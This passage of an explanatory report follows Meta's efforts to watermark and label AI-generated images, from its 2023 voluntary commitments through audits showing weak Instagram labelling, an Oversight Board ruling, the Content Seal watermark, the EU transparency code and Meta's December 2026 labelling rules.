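The checker catches at least 90% of pictures only if people crop no more than about 18% of them this much. Given the uncertainty in the Reuters result, that limit could be anywhere from about 14% to 25%. If people cropped half of the pictures this much, the checker would catch about 73%. EBU Spotlight calls cropping one of the most common changes people make to images, but the share cropped this much is unknown.

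Barrington's argument is strongest for pictures that people share without trying to hide where they came from. Catching even 45% of cropped pictures means identifying many that would otherwise go unrecognised. The argument is weaker when applied to the people Feizi has in mind, who can try to remove the watermark or switch to a generator that never adds one.

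## From marked image to labelled post: Meta's provenance commitments

Few people will upload a picture from their feed to a checker, so most will learn that it is synthetic only if the generator marks it, the mark survives editing and uploading, the platform reads the mark, and the app shows a label. Meta makes image generators and also runs Facebook, Instagram and Threads, so for pictures made with its own generators, it controls everything except what users do to the file between generating and uploading it.

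### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Meta and six other AI companies accepted voluntary commitments in July 2023, which the White House published in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The fifth was to "develop and deploy mechanisms that enable users to understand" whether audio or visual content "is AI-generated, including robust provenance, watermarking, or both". Under this wording, a company could keep the commitment with metadata alone.

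The duty also covers only models more powerful than the best of mid-2023, which for images was OpenAI's DALL-E 2, and only systems that a company introduces after it has developed its watermarking. Emu probably met the first condition, since Meta's raters preferred it to SDXL, a newer model than DALL-E 2. Imagine opened before it had a watermark, so Meta could have argued that the site didn't meet the second. Instead, Meta promised in December 2023 to add a watermark within weeks.

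The companies also agreed to develop tools for determining whether their own systems had made a piece of content. They set no deadline and did not specify who could use them. Meta opened its public checker three years later, for a model built after 2023.

In a post on 6 February 2024, Nick Clegg said Meta was building tools to find the "AI generated" information in the C2PA and IPTC standards. Meta would use them to label pictures from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Adobe, Midjourney and Shutterstock as those companies added metadata to their output. The labels were to appear "in the coming months", in every language the apps supported.

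Meta's plan for labelling other companies' pictures relied on metadata, which is easy to miss because Clegg used the phrase "invisible markers" for both metadata and watermarks. He did not promise that Meta would read Google's SynthID or any other company's watermark, so this half of the plan did not use the kind of mark designed to survive a screenshot.

Video and audio generators were not yet adding such signals on the same scale, so Meta required people who posted realistic AI video or audio to disclose it, and might penalise those who did not. Meta's announcement did not include this requirement for still images.

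### The "AI info" label

Meta began labelling a wider range of AI content in May 2024, after its Oversight Board recommended labels in a case about a misleadingly edited video of President Biden. Meta set up the Board to review its decisions about what stays on its platforms. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025), the company applied the label, which came to read "AI info", when its software detected a standard AI signal in an image or when the user disclosed that the content was AI-generated.

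According to Meta's figures for 1 to 29 October 2024, users saw the label on more than 360 million pieces of content on Facebook and more than 330 million on Instagram. Instagram displayed it over a trillion times, and people interacted with it about 60 million times, roughly once in every 17,000 displays. Few people looked for more detail, although many may have read the label without clicking.

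These numbers are large, but Meta gave no estimate of how many AI-generated posts went without a label, so the labels could still be missing from most of the synthetic images on its platforms.

### The objection to relying on markers

David Evan Harris and Lawrence Norden, writing in IEEE Spectrum in 2024, and Hany Farid, speaking to Wired, criticised Meta's plan for depending on markers. Such a system misses any file that has lost its markers and any picture from a generator that never added them.

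Clegg, writing for Meta, acknowledged that it was not yet possible to identify all AI-generated content and that people could strip out invisible markers. Meta was also working on classifiers, which look for signs of AI generation in the content itself and so need no marker.

Meta's case for going ahead was that shared standards let any platform read any company's marks, that a watermark and metadata together are harder to lose than either alone, and that user disclosure covers some of what software cannot detect. Other companies were also adopting shared standards. The day after Clegg's post, IPTC reported that OpenAI had started adding C2PA metadata to DALL-E images. MIT Technology Review's *Why Big Tech’s watermarking plans are some welcome good news* (2024) called the C2PA standard promising and reported that Google had joined C2PA's steering committee on 8 February.

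People determined to deceive could get around such a system, but it could still work well for everyone else, as long as labels reliably appear on files that nobody has tampered with.

### What the audits found

In autumn 2025, the publication Indicator tested how well platforms label AI-generated content. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. Indicator found that Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools. Meta did not dispute the findings and, like Pinterest and TikTok, described labelling as a work in progress.

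Indicator repeated its audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Instagram labelled 15 of 105, or 14%, the lowest share of the five platforms. It was also the only platform that had not improved since the first audit.

IPTC inferred from the results which marks each platform seems to read. OpenAI and Google put their AI signal inside signed C2PA credentials, while Meta AI writes it in the ordinary, unsigned IPTC field. The table combines IPTC's inferences with the shares Indicator reported.

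| Platform | Reads the unsigned IPTC field | Reads C2PA credentials | AI posts labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | No | Yes | 67% |
| Pinterest | Yes | OpenAI's, but not Google's | 67% |
| YouTube | No | OpenAI's, at least | About 50% |
| TikTok | No | Unclear | About a third |
| Instagram | Yes | Apparently not | 14% |

If IPTC is right about Instagram, the app could not use credentials to automatically label pictures from OpenAI or Google. Clegg had named both companies and C2PA two years earlier, and Meta had since joined C2PA's steering committee.

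Meta's choice of format caused the opposite problem on other platforms. LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not recognise Meta AI pictures that Instagram recognised, apparently because they ignore the field in which Meta writes its signal. IPTC recommends that every generator write both kinds of metadata, which would help only with files that keep their metadata. Indicator found that the device used for an upload also affected whether a post got a label, so format cannot explain every failure.

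The audits therefore support a harsher criticism than the one from 2024. Indicator used content from well-known generators, some of them owned by the platforms themselves, and Instagram left most of it unlabelled. Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founder of a deepfake-detection company, told Indicator after the first audit that disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms". Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, said after the second that nobody could take the companies' voluntary commitments seriously. That is a fair criticism of Instagram but goes a little far for the companies as a group, since Google applied C2PA metadata more consistently in the second audit and four platforms improved.

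### The Oversight Board's decision

On 10 March 2026 the Oversight Board ruled on an AI-generated video that purported to show destruction in the Israeli city of Haifa. A Facebook page posing as a news source had posted it on 15 June 2025, two days into the war between Israel and Iran, and it drew more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it. Meta's software did not send the reports to a human reviewer, and outside fact-checkers never reviewed the video. Meta later told the Board that the post needed no label.

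The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) overturned that decision. The Board held that Meta should have applied its "High Risk AI" label, which is for AI content that could seriously mislead the public on an important matter. Only Meta's in-house policy teams can apply this label, and nobody had referred the video to them.

The ordinary "AI info" label could not have appeared automatically either, because Meta could add it that way only to still images, using metadata. For video and audio, the person posting had to disclose the use of AI, which a page posing as a news outlet was unlikely to do.

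Meta had said since February 2024 that it put invisible watermarks on its own photorealistic images, but the Board describes a labelling system that depended on metadata. If that description is complete, a still picture from Meta AI that had lost its metadata would have appeared on Instagram without an automatic label, even if its watermark was intact.

The Board was also concerned by reports that Meta applied C2PA standards inconsistently, even to the output of its own tools. It cited Indicator's first audit as evidence that only a portion of Meta's AI images and videos had Content Credentials and received proper labels. In the second audit, Meta did not seem to add the credentials to anything from meta.ai. The results may differ because the audits used different Meta tools or because Meta changed its practice between them.

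Press coverage blurred the distinction between credentials and watermarks. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs new rules for AI-generated content* (2026) summarised one of the Board's recommendations as making better use of "digital watermarks". The summary is defensible because the Board did recommend invisible watermarks, but the inconsistency the Board criticised concerned C2PA metadata. The Board made no finding about how often Meta added its invisible watermark or how well it worked.

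In the sixth of its seven recommendations, the Board asked Meta to attach provenance information and invisible watermarks to content from its AI tools so that platforms can consistently detect and label it. This includes adding Content Credentials to everything Meta AI generates, as it is created. The Board will count the recommendation as implemented when Meta reports to it on how consistently Meta AI attaches and preserves these marks. Such a report would supply figures that Meta has not published since it announced the watermark in 2023. The Board separately asked Meta to show Content Credentials to users wherever they are available, instead of keeping them in internal systems.

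Before the ruling, Meta had promised on its *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025) page to implement the Board's decision. After the ruling, it first said it would apply a label, the news site DIGIT reported. The original post was already gone, because Meta had disabled the accounts behind the page that had posted it when the Board started asking about them. A label could still help on copies, since the Board had found several unlabelled versions on Meta's platforms weeks after the first post.

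Labelling one video does not fulfil the Board's recommendations, which are not binding on Meta. The human rights group WITNESS said on the day of the ruling that Meta's response to the recommendations would determine whether the ruling had any real effect. Meta's clearest response on watermarking came in July 2026, when it introduced Content Seal, an invisible watermark for images from one new model. Content Seal did not provide the Content Credentials that the Board had asked for on all Meta AI content.

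### Content Seal and the European code

Content Seal is also incompatible with the systems other companies use. Google's SynthID detector cannot read it, and software that looks for C2PA credentials finds nothing in an image marked only with Content Seal. The Verge's *Meta made its own AI detection system* criticizes Meta for not adopting SynthID and says Content Seal sounds like a less accessible and less reliable version of it.

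The case for a shared watermark is strong for viewers, because one check would cover both companies' pictures. But Meta would depend on a competitor for a basic safety function, and anyone who found a way to remove the watermark could use it on both companies' images. The claim about reliability is harder to settle, because Reuters' test of cropped pictures covered only Content Seal.

The European Union's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content lets companies keep separate watermarks while making them easier to check. The code is voluntary, but it helps companies meet the marking obligations of the EU's AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026. In late July, Meta announced that it was signing the code (Reinisch, 2026, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*). The European Commission (2026) lists Meta among the signatories of Section 1, which covers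 companies that provide AI generators.

A year earlier, in July 2025, Meta had refused to sign a different European code, which covers general-purpose AI models, including their documentation, copyright policies and systemic risks. PPC Land points out that a company can reject that code and accept this one without contradicting itself.

According to IPTC, signatories of Section 1 commit to using both an imperceptible watermark and digitally signed metadata. Meta AI's unsigned IPTC field does not meet the second requirement. The code does not name a technology for signed metadata, but IPTC considers C2PA the only one that qualifies. By signing the code, Meta has therefore agreed in practice to much of what the Oversight Board recommended in March.

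Signatories must also give the public a free way to check whether content came from their systems. Meta has a checker, although Reinisch still calls it a "research demo".

The deadline for interoperability is 2 February 2027. At present, a fact-checker with a suspicious picture has to upload it to each company's detector in turn. To end this, the code lets companies use either a common industry standard that routes a query to the right detector or a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that identifies which detector to use. A signpost can be lost in the same ways as any other mark.

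Either method would save time without making any detector more accurate, so Content Seal's checker would still miss many cropped pictures.

As IPTC describes them, neither Section 1 nor Section 2 of the code requires a social network to label a synthetic picture that a private user uploads. Section 1 applies to Meta as the maker of a generator, and Section 2 applies to organisations that use AI to produce content, which must disclose their own deepfakes. The code could make labelling much easier for Instagram by providing signed metadata and free detectors, but whether viewers see a label in the feed remains largely up to Meta.

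### The rules of 2 December 2026

Meta changed its labelling rules on 2 December 2026, nearly three years after Clegg's post, with immediate effect. People who share realistic AI-generated images, video or audio must now label them, and Instagram and Facebook may stop recommending posts that lack a label. According to EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026), the requirement previously covered only realistic video and audio.

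Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* that when Meta detects an unlabelled post that needs a label, it limits the post's reach and notifies the person who posted it, who can add the label or ask for a review. Meta stops recommending accounts that repeatedly break the rule to new audiences. Obviously unreal content and pictures with minimal edits need no label.

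Meta is also replacing "AI info" with a label that reads "AI content". The Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Facebook та Instagram каратимуть за прихований ШІ* (2026) adds that Instagram will warn people during upload if it detects watermarks or other signs of AI tools. Invisible watermarks may now play a part in labelling, but the report does not specify which watermarks Instagram can read, and people often use "watermark" to mean metadata as well. Meta admits that its detection makes mistakes and misses some content.

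The penalty matters only if Meta detects the post, so the new rules depend on the same ability that the audits found lacking. Suppose a creator gains some extra reach by leaving the label off and loses some if Meta notices. If Meta catches a share p of such posts, hiding the use of AI pays on average whenever

(1 − p) × gain > p × loss

Instagram labelled one in seven of Indicator's posts in March 2026. At that rate, the loss from being caught would have to be more than six times the gain from going undetected before honesty became the better choice. Meta may detect more now than it did in March. The threat to a whole account also raises the loss for people who post often, but less so for someone who opens a new page for each scheme.

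The temptation is stronger when posts can earn money. The page that posted the Haifa video was eligible to earn income through Meta's Stars programme until Meta removed it. In *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* (2026), the Oversight Board argues that the platforms' business model, which rewards engagement, helps sustain deceptive AI content in wartime. Limiting recommendations is Meta's first measure on unlabelled AI pictures to address that incentive. Harrison Dupré doubts that Meta will enforce it effectively, given how much deceptive AI content its platforms already host.
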